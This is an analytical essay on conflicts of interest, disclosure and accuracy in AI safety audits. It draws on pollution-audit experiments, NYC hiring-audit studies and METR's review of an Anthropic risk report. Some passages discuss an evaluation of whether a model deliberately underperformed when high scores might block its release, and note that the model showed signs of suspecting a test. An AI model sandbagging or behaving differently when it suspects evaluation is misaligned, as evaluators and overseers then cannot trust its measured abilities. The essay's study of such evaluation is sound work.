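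Auditors can be strictest about the roles with the most influence. Someone who recently left a developer could explain how the developer's records are organised but take no part in grading tests or writing conclusions. Even this might break California's rule if explaining the records counts as performing the audit, so the firm should get legal advice or ask the agency first. If an organisation keeps a conflicted expert because it found no one else, it should state whom it looked for and add a reviewer. Auditors should be less flexible about shares, job negotiations and self-review, because they can usually avoid these conflicts by planning ahead.

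Excluding evaluators is not enough to manage conflicts that arise from strong convictions. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators may hold views about AI as long as these don't determine the findings in advance, and acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way of measuring political or ideological conflicts. They also recommend recording a plan before testing begins, which is a useful safeguard whether the evaluator came from a developer or from a campaign against one.

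The shortage should ease if more people enter the field. Kalkar and colleagues propose professional certificates and grants for new evaluators, and several organisations could combine their skills in one audit. Until then, some audits will go ahead with conflicts that could be avoided if there were more auditors, and the auditors should state this in their reports.

### A model conflict statement

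The following statement, for an invented auditor and developer, includes the organisation's ties, the conflicts it removed and those it kept.

> Larkfield Audit examined whether Developer X followed its frontier AI framework in 2028. Developer X chose Larkfield and paid a fixed fee of $1.2 million, about 8% of Larkfield's yearly income. It also supplied computing credits worth $150,000, which Larkfield used only for this audit. Neither payment depended on the findings. Larkfield has no other business with Developer X and owns no shares in any AI developer, but it hopes to win next year's audit. All nine team members declared their interests and those of their close family before starting, and updated them during the work. Larkfield replaced one proposed member because his wife owns shares in Developer X. Another member left Developer X's security team 19 months before the audit. She took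 no part in assessing security, but she knows four of the 31 people the team interviewed. The team's biosecurity specialist owns $10,000–50,000 of shares in a rival developer and cannot sell them until 2030. Larkfield approached six other specialists, but none was available. An outside reviewer with access to all the evidence repeated his analysis and reached the same conclusions on all but one point, which the report describes. Larkfield's outside director, whose pay does not depend on this contract, decided how to handle these conflicts and recorded the reasons. Developer X rejected one proposed team member without giving a reason. It read two drafts and could correct facts and request redactions, but it could not change the conclusions. Larkfield will update this statement if any team member accepts a job with Developer X within 12 months.

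## Do disclosure and independence rules make audits more accurate?

Readers can learn from a statement like Larkfield's what might have influenced an audit, but the audit may still be wrong. Rules on disclosure and independence can change how auditors work, how readers judge the report and how the audited company behaves. Only a change in how auditors work makes the audit itself more accurate. Readers benefit from learning to distrust a biased report, but their distrust doesn't make it less biased.

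Researchers have studied the effects of disclosure and independence rules in pollution control, paid advice, medicine and hiring software. None of the studies below involved AI safety auditors, so their results apply only by analogy, and some of the analogies are weak.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the strongest evidence on auditors' conduct, from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state has required audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

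The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

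Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to a reformed system. It differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
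- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at some of those plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

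| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

At the ordinary plants, auditors reported 7% of dust readings above the limit, but in the back-checks, 59% were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. The back-check readings did not cluster there, as they would have if plants had aimed for that range to save money on pollution control.

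The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. That could have happened because more honest firms signed up for the new system, so Duflo and colleagues also looked at firms that worked under both. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed rules. Their conduct depended on who hired them, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their work.

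The plants changed their behaviour too. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The effects on air pollution and on the share of readings within the limit were too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the 0.21 difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

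The plants that cut their pollution were the worst polluters, and Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. Plants that exceeded the limit by less than half faced a closure warning or disconnection from utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have led plants to cut pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

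The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but they weren't assigned at random. The researchers also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Higher pay without back-checks might only have increased dishonest auditors' profits, and a flat fee would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient firm. The experiment lasted only two years, and the college staff might have started colluding with auditors in a longer one.

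None of the four changes involved disclosing conflicts of interest, so the experiment supports independent appointment, independent payment and repeated checks, but doesn't show whether conflict statements help. It also gives a reason to doubt rules that let companies hire their own auditors. Gujarat already had certification and a three-year limit, much shorter than the ten years allowed by the EU's Digital Services Act, and its auditors still falsified readings.

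### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make an adviser more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally don't discount advice from biased advisers as much as they should, even when they know about the conflict, and that disclosure can lead advisers to exaggerate more. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel morally free to exaggerate, and may also do it to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply.

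Whether disclosure helps the listener depends on which effect is larger. Let b be the bias in the advice and d the amount that the listener takes off. The listener's remaining error is then:

error = b − d

Disclosing a conflict of interest reduces readers' error only if their discounting increases by more than the evaluator's exaggeration. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator overstates how often a model's safeguards work by 10 percentage points, and readers who don't know about its conflict subtract 2, which leaves an error of 8. After disclosing the conflict, the evaluator overstates the figure by 16 points and readers subtract 6. They are more sceptical than before, but their error has grown to 10 points.

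*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up studies of both mechanisms, strategic exaggeration and moral licensing. Strategic exaggeration seems less likely in an AI evaluation that reports a success rate from logged runs, because anyone with the logs could recalculate it. An auditor judging whether a company's security was "adequate" has much more room to exaggerate. Moral licensing could affect either kind of work, because a team that has published a long conflict statement may feel it has already dealt with the problem and take less care over a borderline judgement.

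Later experiments have given mixed results. Some suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harmful effects, according to Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020). But Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Although Cain is defending his own earlier findings, the argument fits AI auditing well, because readers can't easily tell how far an evaluator has softened its wording to keep its access to a developer.

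Reputation might keep advisers honest without disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, describes an experiment in which advisers told clients about the values of jars of coins and had an incentive to talk up one jar. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

In that market, though, a reputation for honesty brings in business because the client relies on the advice. The client in AI auditing is usually the developer, who may prefer an auditor known for leniency. The Gujarat audit firms competed hard for clients, which led to cheap, unreliable reports. Competition would do more good if insurers or large customers chose the auditor, because they would lose money by relying on a false assurance.

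In experiments like these, advisers can't get rid of the conflicts that researchers assign them. A real audit firm that must disclose a tester's shares in the company being audited can replace the tester first. Disclosure rules may therefore prevent some conflicts, which these experiments can't measure. This is a better argument for detailed conflict statements than the hope that readers will correct for the conflicts they disclose.

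Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. The evidence counts against treating disclosure as a substitute for removing the conflict. It doesn't justify dropping disclosure, because readers who don't know about a conflict have no reason to give the audit's findings less weight.

### How readers weigh methods and funding

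Doctors reading about a drug trial, like readers of an AI audit, weren't present for the work and can't repeat it, and a company with money at stake may have paid for it. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 503 specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 responded. Each doctor read summaries of three invented trials of invented drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous the trial was and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding.

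NEJM Clinician reports that the doctors had more confidence in the more rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. American Medical News (2012) reports that they were 52% as likely to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after one funded by the NIH. Weaker methods can't explain this difference, because the trials compared were equally rigorous.

The doctors may have had good reason to discount industry-funded research. As The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out, a summary can't reveal whether the funder withheld data, left negative trials unpublished or had someone else write the paper. If those problems are more common in industry research, a doctor should trust it less even when the stated methods look good. But examples of misconduct by drug companies don't establish how often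 it happens, or whether other funders are much better, so nobody knew whether the doctors had discounted the research by the right amount.

Other studies found less effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing either had a large effect on their confidence in a trial's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding made no clear difference to how credible or relevant they considered a trial of an invented drug, even though they were critical of the industry. According to NEJM Clinician, the industry disclosure in the American study also mentioned a financial tie of the lead author. The doctors may have reacted to that tie as well as to the funding, which might help explain why the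 results differ.

The Dutch study also suggests that readers' own interests affect how they judge research. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or received money from a drug company found the trial more credible, while those with more scientific experience found it less credible. These were associations, so contact with companies may not have caused the trust. An investor in an AI developer might likewise read a favourable audit generously, and no disclosure by the auditor would correct for that.

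These studies measured doctors' opinions of trials. They did not test whether those opinions were right, or whether the people running trials behave better when they have to declare their funding. They support methods disclosure more clearly than conflict disclosure, at least for expert readers, because the American doctors responded strongly to rigour when the summary described it. Kesselheim and colleagues call financial disclosure important but consider other steps more fundamental, including complete reporting of results, access to protocols and data, and independent review of outcomes.

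An AI audit is harder to interpret than a summary of a clinical trial. Doctors learn how to judge trials, and most trials follow familiar conventions. An insurance manager who reads that an evaluator used a certain harness and a budget of 100 million tokens may not know whether that was a serious attempt. The manager will probably understand the funding more easily than the methods, and so may trust a weak test by a charity over a strong one by a commercial firm.

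### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers AI software that ranks or screens job applicants. An employer that uses such software must have it audited every year for bias by race and sex, publish the audit on its website, and notify applicants. The auditor must be independent, with no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome.

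For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these audits on the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

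The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only software that weighs heavily in an employment decision, and each employer decides whether its own software qualifies. Outsiders can't see how much weight a manager gives to a score. An employer that hasn't published an audit may use no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ for other kinds of jobs.

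The published results were suspiciously good. The audits compare groups using an impact ratio. If the software passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in related interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

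Published audits can be misleading as a group even if each one is accurate. Suppose employers commission 100 accurate audits, and 40 find a ratio below 0.8. If employers publish all 60 favourable reports and two of the others, about 97% of the published reports will be favourable, although 40% of the tools had a problem. *Null Compliance* found the pattern one would expect if employers published selectively, but it can't prove that they did. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the software.

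Local Law 144 gave employers a reason not to publish bad audit results. It sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result doesn't break the law, but publishing one could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. The researchers calculated that fines for not complying could reach at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. One employer told them it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. This is evidence that the law changed one company's behaviour, but not that it made any software fairer.

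The audits were also hard to use and to find. None of the 13 distinct reports explained its results well enough to help an applicant decide what to do. The city keeps no central collection of audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all 116 public audits its search found up to early November 2024, and describes extensive difficulties in identifying them. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let the auditor, or whoever sets standards for auditors, decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

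Official checks did little to make up for these gaps. The city's consumer protection agency reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and flagged one problem, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. The New York State Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same 32. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews. In this case, a second reviewer with the same documents caught failings that publication alone had not corrected.

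The Digital Services Act's audit rules require more than New York's, including a declaration of the auditor's interests. But a declaration doesn't by itself show that an audit was accurate. To measure accuracy, someone would have to repeat part of the audit, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

### Applying the evidence to AI safety audits

The Illinois audit rule avoids some of New York's problems. It applies to only a handful of very large companies, so a missing report should be easy to notice. Whether a company is covered depends on its computing power and revenue, not on how much weight a manager gives to a score. But like New York's rule, it can leave companies with a reason not to publish. A published report of a broken safety commitment could help someone suing the developer, and a first penalty of at most $1 million may be small compared with the cost of a large lawsuit.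 Voluntary evaluations are more exposed to selective publication. METR agreed to let companies leave its Frontier Risk Report without public notice, which would have allowed such selection whether or not any company used the option.

Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be hard to copy with so few AI auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer and one has a conflict, random assignment means choosing between two, though it would still stop the developer from picking the more lenient one. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI company's auditor would.

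Finding people to do the back-checks would be harder. The colleges that did them in Gujarat belonged to a separate class of auditor and could never compete for the same plants as the auditors they checked. In AI, the obvious reviewer of one evaluator's work is a rival evaluator, which might gain business by finding fault. A government institute would be a better choice if it had the staff and a legal right to the evidence.

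The reforms are hard to test because there are few AI developers. Even with 473 plants, Duflo and colleagues couldn't test the four changes separately. Suppose a regulator had only six developers and randomly assigned three to a reformed audit system. The best possible result would be that all three reformed audits were more accurate than all three ordinary ones. Because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, that would happen by chance one time in 20 even if the reform did nothing. Any less clear result would be weak evidence. Policymakers will probably have to choose rules for AI auditors without such a trial.

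The lack of agreed measurements is a serious obstacle for evaluations and a smaller one for compliance audits. The Gujarat auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same technology, so a large and consistent gap pointed to false reporting. By contrast, two honest AI evaluators can get very different results from the same model. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending only on how METR counted cheating. If a regulator paid evaluators for agreeing with a back-check, they might learn to copy the checker's methods, including its mistakes.

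By contrast, whether a company held a safety review before a release is a question of fact. A second auditor could draw a fresh sample of decisions, look for the reviews and compare the results with the first auditor's. The Gujarat evidence therefore applies best to the compliance audits that Illinois will require, even though the Illinois legislature didn't adopt any of the four Gujarat measures.

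A regulator could test an AI evaluator's accuracy by having faults planted for it to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Similarly, an AI developer supervised by a regulator could train hidden faults into copies of a model and mix them with ordinary copies before giving them all to an evaluator. If ten faults were planted and the evaluator found them all, it would probably detect at least 74% of similar ones (0.05^(1/10), at one-sided 95% confidence). Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, and an evaluator that expects the test may search harder than usual. But the test would measure accuracy directly, which conflict statements and descriptions of methods can't do.

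## How can an outsider judge a published audit?

A customer, journalist or insurer usually has to judge an audit from its published text and perhaps the developer's reply, because they can't plant faults in a model to see whether the evaluator finds them. The six questions below, asked in order, help them decide how far to rely on the audit.

| Question | Disclosure that answers it | What to infer if it is missing |
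|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the auditor conclude? | The claim, the criteria, the model versions and the dates covered | Assume the narrowest conclusion that fits the wording |
| Could the method have found the problem? | Elicitation, number of runs or sample size, and which result would have counted as bad news | Give a clean result little weight, but take a reported failure seriously |
| Did the auditor see enough? | Access, time, refused requests, and who chose the records | Assume that the developer chose what the auditor saw |
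| Who could influence the result or the text? | Payments, other ties, and the developer's rights over the draft | Assume that the developer chose and paid the auditor and read the draft |
| What is missing from the text? | Limitations, redaction notes, and the auditor's view of whether the cuts matter | Assume that there are gaps of unknown size |
| Can anyone check it? | Published data, a named reviewer who saw the evidence, or a repeat by someone else | Trust the audit no more than the auditor |

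Asking the questions in this order saves effort. If the auditor checked only whether a company had a safety policy, a reader who wants to know whether the model is safe can stop after the first question, no matter how independent the auditor was.

An auditor may agree with a developer's conclusion but not with the argument for it. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report inadequate, but still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR relied partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. Anthropic and a critic could therefore have summarized METR's position very differently, and both summaries could have been true.

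A missing disclosure doesn't prove that the auditor is hiding something, and how much to infer from it depends on how common the disclosure is. Suppose half of all evaluators are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones report how many runs they made. A report without that number has a 22% chance of coming from a careful evaluator. If hardly anyone reports it, say 10% of careful evaluators and 5% of careless ones, the chance is still 49%. Leaving out the number of runs in a biological weapons test is therefore more suspicious now that evaluators have the STREAM criteria to follow. The first compliance audits under the Illinois law will have no such convention to follow, so readers should infer less from what they omit.

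### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk of catastrophe from the company's own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. The reviewed section covers AI that does AI research and development, which could make models more dangerous faster than anyone can prepare for.

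METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither conclusion covers models that Anthropic finished later. On the day it published these conclusions, METR also published a longer companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate is for October, so a reader shouldn't apply it to the July models.

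METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's report and found a discrepancy, which shows that its method can detect at least one kind of problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out its doubts. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

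It is harder to tell whether the method behind a "low" risk rating could have shown a higher risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make structured claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly verify or disprove, and that the science of losing control of AI is at an early stage. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. If she is right, "low" is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

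METR saw far more than most outside reviewers do. It worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its access included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing use and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to METR's own account, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. METR wrote that its understanding of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. More information might therefore have changed its view again.

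Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, but a reader could reasonably ask how many free tokens it can use before it becomes operationally dependent. Two Anthropic researchers also spent a lot of time collecting data, doing analysis and giving feedback for METR, so the company helped produce some of the evidence about itself. But according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that they simply found what they expected.

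Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. It is hard to predict how that would have affected what it wanted from the review, because news of rapid progress might attract investors but might also attract regulators if a warning threshold had been crossed.

Readers should go by the publication terms stated in the audit itself, because the same two organisations may work together under several agreements. METR states at the top of the November review that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* had reported different terms, under which METR would be able to publish without prior approval, subject only to limited redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, described the work for the November review as separate from the company's new programme of embedded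 evaluators.

Anthropic made extensive use of its right to redact. METR wrote that the company cut most of the evidence that was most informative for METR's conclusions about risk in the companion study. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says the review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. A reader therefore knows roughly where the gaps are but can't tell whether the missing evidence supports METR's interpretation, and METR says much of that evidence could be read in several ways.

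For now, no outsider can fully check the result. McCandlish acknowledged this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), though he thought Anthropic had made the right choice. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement gives some support to the finding on acceleration, because Anthropic had access to all the evidence and had just been told that its public report was too reassuring. It gives weaker support to the finding of low risk, because that finding suits Anthropic.

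A reader can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic's public report understated how fast its research was accelerating. But the reader has to rely on METR's judgement that the July models posed little risk. The review provides no grounds for calling Anthropic's current models safe.

Counting redactions is a poor way to compare audits, as a short review that METR had published two weeks earlier shows: *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed that review but made no redactions. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They had seen much less than the November team and so had less confidential information to reveal, which means the lack of redactions doesn't show that their review was more open.

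### When the developer summarises the test

In a system card, the developer often describes the outside test in its own words. The reader then has to judge the developer's summary as well as the evaluator's work.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for evaluators summarizes Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, and the summary raises the same questions as a system card. The narrow conclusion is that the model did not deliberately fail that test, even when it had reason to think that high scores might block its release. This doesn't show that the model would never hide an ability, or that its abilities are safe.

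The signs of suspicion in 52% of these runs make the result less informative than it appears. Suppose Apollo had made 100 runs and found no deliberate failures. Readers could conclude, at one-sided 95% confidence, that the model would deliberately fail less than about 3% of the time. But only the 48 runs without signs of suspicion can show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and with 48 runs the upper limit rises to about 6%. Even that may be too low, because the model could have been suspicious in some of those runs without writing it down.

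Readers can learn something about access from the 52% figure, since nobody could have produced it without reading the model's reasoning. Publishing it also suggests candour on OpenAI's part, because the figure weakens a reassuring result. But OpenAI was using the test to illustrate good reporting, and a company writing a system card for a product launch has more reason to leave such a figure out.

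Readers should compare a system card's summary of an outside evaluation with the evaluator's own report, if there is one. They should check whether the developer has dropped a caveat, reported only some of the tests, or turned "we found no evidence" into "the model cannot". If the evaluator has published no report, a statement from it that it read the summary and considers it fair would be some reassurance. Without either, readers have only the developer's account of the test, which may not match the evaluator's conclusions even if it names the evaluator.

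A correct number in a system card can also give an outdated picture of the company. Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times, while METR's companion study put it at 1.9, according to Infobae. METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The two estimates are compatible, since METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. But someone who read only the system card wouldn't have known that more recent evidence pointed to a higher figure.

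### Two disclosures that could both satisfy Illinois

Items (D) to (F) of the audit clause passed by the Illinois General Assembly cover the audit's personnel, its conflicts of interest, and its methods and information. An invented auditor, Pellworth, could answer them like this after auditing an invented company, Developer Y:

> (D) Personnel: Ana Moreno, James Whitfield, Sunita Rao and Tomas Lindqvist.
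>
> (E) Conflicts of interest: Pellworth's staff declare their interests every year, and a partner reviews the declarations. No member of the audit team has a conflict of interest.
>
> (F) Methodology and information reviewed: Pellworth followed a risk-based approach consistent with generally accepted auditing standards. The team reviewed policies, records and technical documents, and interviewed relevant staff.

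Every sentence could be true, and the disclosure arguably meets all three requirements. Pellworth could also have written this about the same audit:

> (D) Personnel: Ana Moreno led the audit and decided its conclusions. James Whitfield and Sunita Rao tested the company's controls. Tomas Lindqvist, a microbiologist employed by Norrby Laboratory, assessed how the company applied its thresholds for biological weapons. (E) Conflicts of interest: Another division of Pellworth earned $300,000 this year, about 1% of Pellworth's income, by installing Developer Y's models for other clients. Nobody on the team works in that division. Whitfield worked on Developer Y's billing software until 2026 and owns no shares in the company. A director with no role in winning the contract reviewed these facts before the audit began and decided that the team could proceed. (F) Methodology and information reviewed: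 We checked compliance from 1 January to 30 June 2028 against versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the company's framework. The company's register listed 140 decisions to let staff use new models, but its computing logs showed 146. We examined the six missing from the register and a random 40 of the rest. We also tried to start an unapproved model on two systems. We interviewed 22 people and chose 17 of them ourselves. A company lawyer attended nine of the interviews. We could read incident records only on the company's premises and could not take notes. The company refused to show us training logs for one unreleased model, citing trade secrets, so we reach no conclusion about that model.

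Both versions name the same four people. Only the longer one shows that Moreno decided the conclusions, so readers know whose ties matter most. It also shows that Lindqvist works for a different organisation, Norrby Laboratory. Readers of the short version would probably assume that he works for Pellworth, and wouldn't think to check whether Norrby does business with Developer Y.

The short version gives Pellworth's verdict on conflicts of interest without the facts behind it. Pellworth evidently doesn't count Whitfield's old job as a conflict, and the Illinois clause doesn't expressly cover the firm's own business. The longer version gives readers enough detail to disagree with the verdict. Some might consider $300,000 too much even at 1% of the firm's income, or want to know whether the installation business is growing. The longer version also shows that the person who cleared the team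 had not helped to win the contract, which readers can't tell from the short version.

The two versions differ most in how they describe methods. The short version refers to "records", so readers can't tell whether the team read five decisions or all of them. The longer version gives readers enough detail to work out what the sample supports. For example, if Pellworth reports elsewhere that two of the 40 sampled decisions lacked approval, the company could have skipped approval for as many as 18 of the 140, at one-sided 95% confidence. The six unlisted decisions show that the company's register was incomplete and that the auditors looked for a second source instead of relying on the register.

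The details about interviews and access also affect how readers should interpret the findings. An engineer may be less frank about skipped reviews with a company lawyer in the room. The refusal to provide training logs limits the conclusion, and Pellworth discloses that limit. Readers of the short version would naturally assume that "substantially complied" covered the unreleased model too.

The longer version reveals no test questions, model designs or security weaknesses. Developer Y might want to cut the sentence about the refused logs, but it would struggle to argue that the refusal is a trade secret.

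### What if the auditor discloses everything and does poor work?

A careless auditor could copy the longer version and change the numbers. Auditors can meet requirements to disclose particular facts without doing good work.

Detailed claims are easier to disprove than vague ones. Someone with access to the company could find out whether Pellworth interviewed 22 people, but not whether it interviewed "relevant staff". Detail deters a dishonest auditor only if somebody is likely to check, and there are several ways to arrange that.

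A second evaluator could repeat part of the audit. If an auditor made up 10 of its 100 reported results, a second evaluator who repeated 20 chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of repeating at least one invented result. This works better for facts, such as whether an approval exists, than for measurements of what a model can do.

An inspector could instead read the auditor's working papers (interview notes, transcripts, calculations and drafts). These could reveal a serious finding that the auditor dropped before publication. A second evaluator might miss that finding if it repeated only the published tests. The inspector could also check whether the evidence justified a word like "adequate". For METR's November study, an inspector could start with the full, roughly 100-page report that METR gave to Anthropic. But working papers can't reveal evidence that the auditor never looked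 for, and a dishonest auditor could falsify them.

The laws give inspectors little help. Illinois doesn't expressly require the auditor to keep its working papers, and the developer may have stopped the auditor from copying documents, so an inspector might find a conclusion without the evidence for it. California's AB 1405 is more useful because it requires documents to be kept for ten years, though it doesn't set up routine inspections.

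Accreditation checks the auditing organisation, usually before it takes on the work. An accrediting body could examine whether an auditor has competent staff, sound procedures and enough independence, and could withdraw its approval if the auditor's work proved poor. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, fathomai reports that Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation before any other part of the system because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Established firms like his could gain if accreditation made it harder for newcomers to compete, but his description of the clients' problem is plausible.

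An accrediting body needs a standard to measure auditors against. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, told fathomai that she has to work with clients every time to define what a good result is. If a client helps write the criteria, an auditor can follow them perfectly and still miss what matters to the public. The accrediting body could at least require the auditor to publish the criteria and state who proposed them.

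Accreditation alone would be the weakest of these checks, as the false readings reported by Gujarat's certified auditors suggest. It would be more useful if the accrediting body regularly inspected working papers, paid for repeat tests, and withdrew accreditation from auditors for serious failures.

### Can readers without technical training use the disclosures?

Most readers lack the knowledge to judge technical methods, and a long methods section may even impress them for the wrong reasons.

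Outsiders can answer several of the six questions without specialist knowledge. Anyone can check which dates an audit covers and whether the company paid for it, refused access to records, or could change the text. In the invented audit, any reader can see that Pellworth reached no conclusion about one model.

Lay readers can rely on experts for the technical questions, as investors rely on analysts to read company accounts. This works only if the disclosures are public and detailed enough for an expert to use. For example, OpenAI had stated the answer format for a virology test, which let Reed and colleagues show that o3's score might hide an improvement. An insurer with a lot of money at stake could hire its own expert.

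Experts who comment on audits have their own opinions. thezvi read METR's November findings as a sign that time was running out to prevent a disaster, and wanted Congress to see the full report. METR's own conclusions were more cautious. Lay readers should look for commentators who disagree, and check whether they disagree about the facts or about what the facts mean.

Expertise doesn't help much when the evidence is missing. An AI researcher who reads METR's companion study can spot weaknesses in the published argument, but knows little more than anyone else about the redacted evidence. Cotra similarly argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Inspection would help most, because a qualified person could examine the redacted evidence and publish a short statement that lay readers could understand. Accreditation would add a simpler check, because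 lay readers could look up whether the auditor had met a minimum standard even if they couldn't judge the audit themselves.

### Do candid auditors look worse than silent ones?

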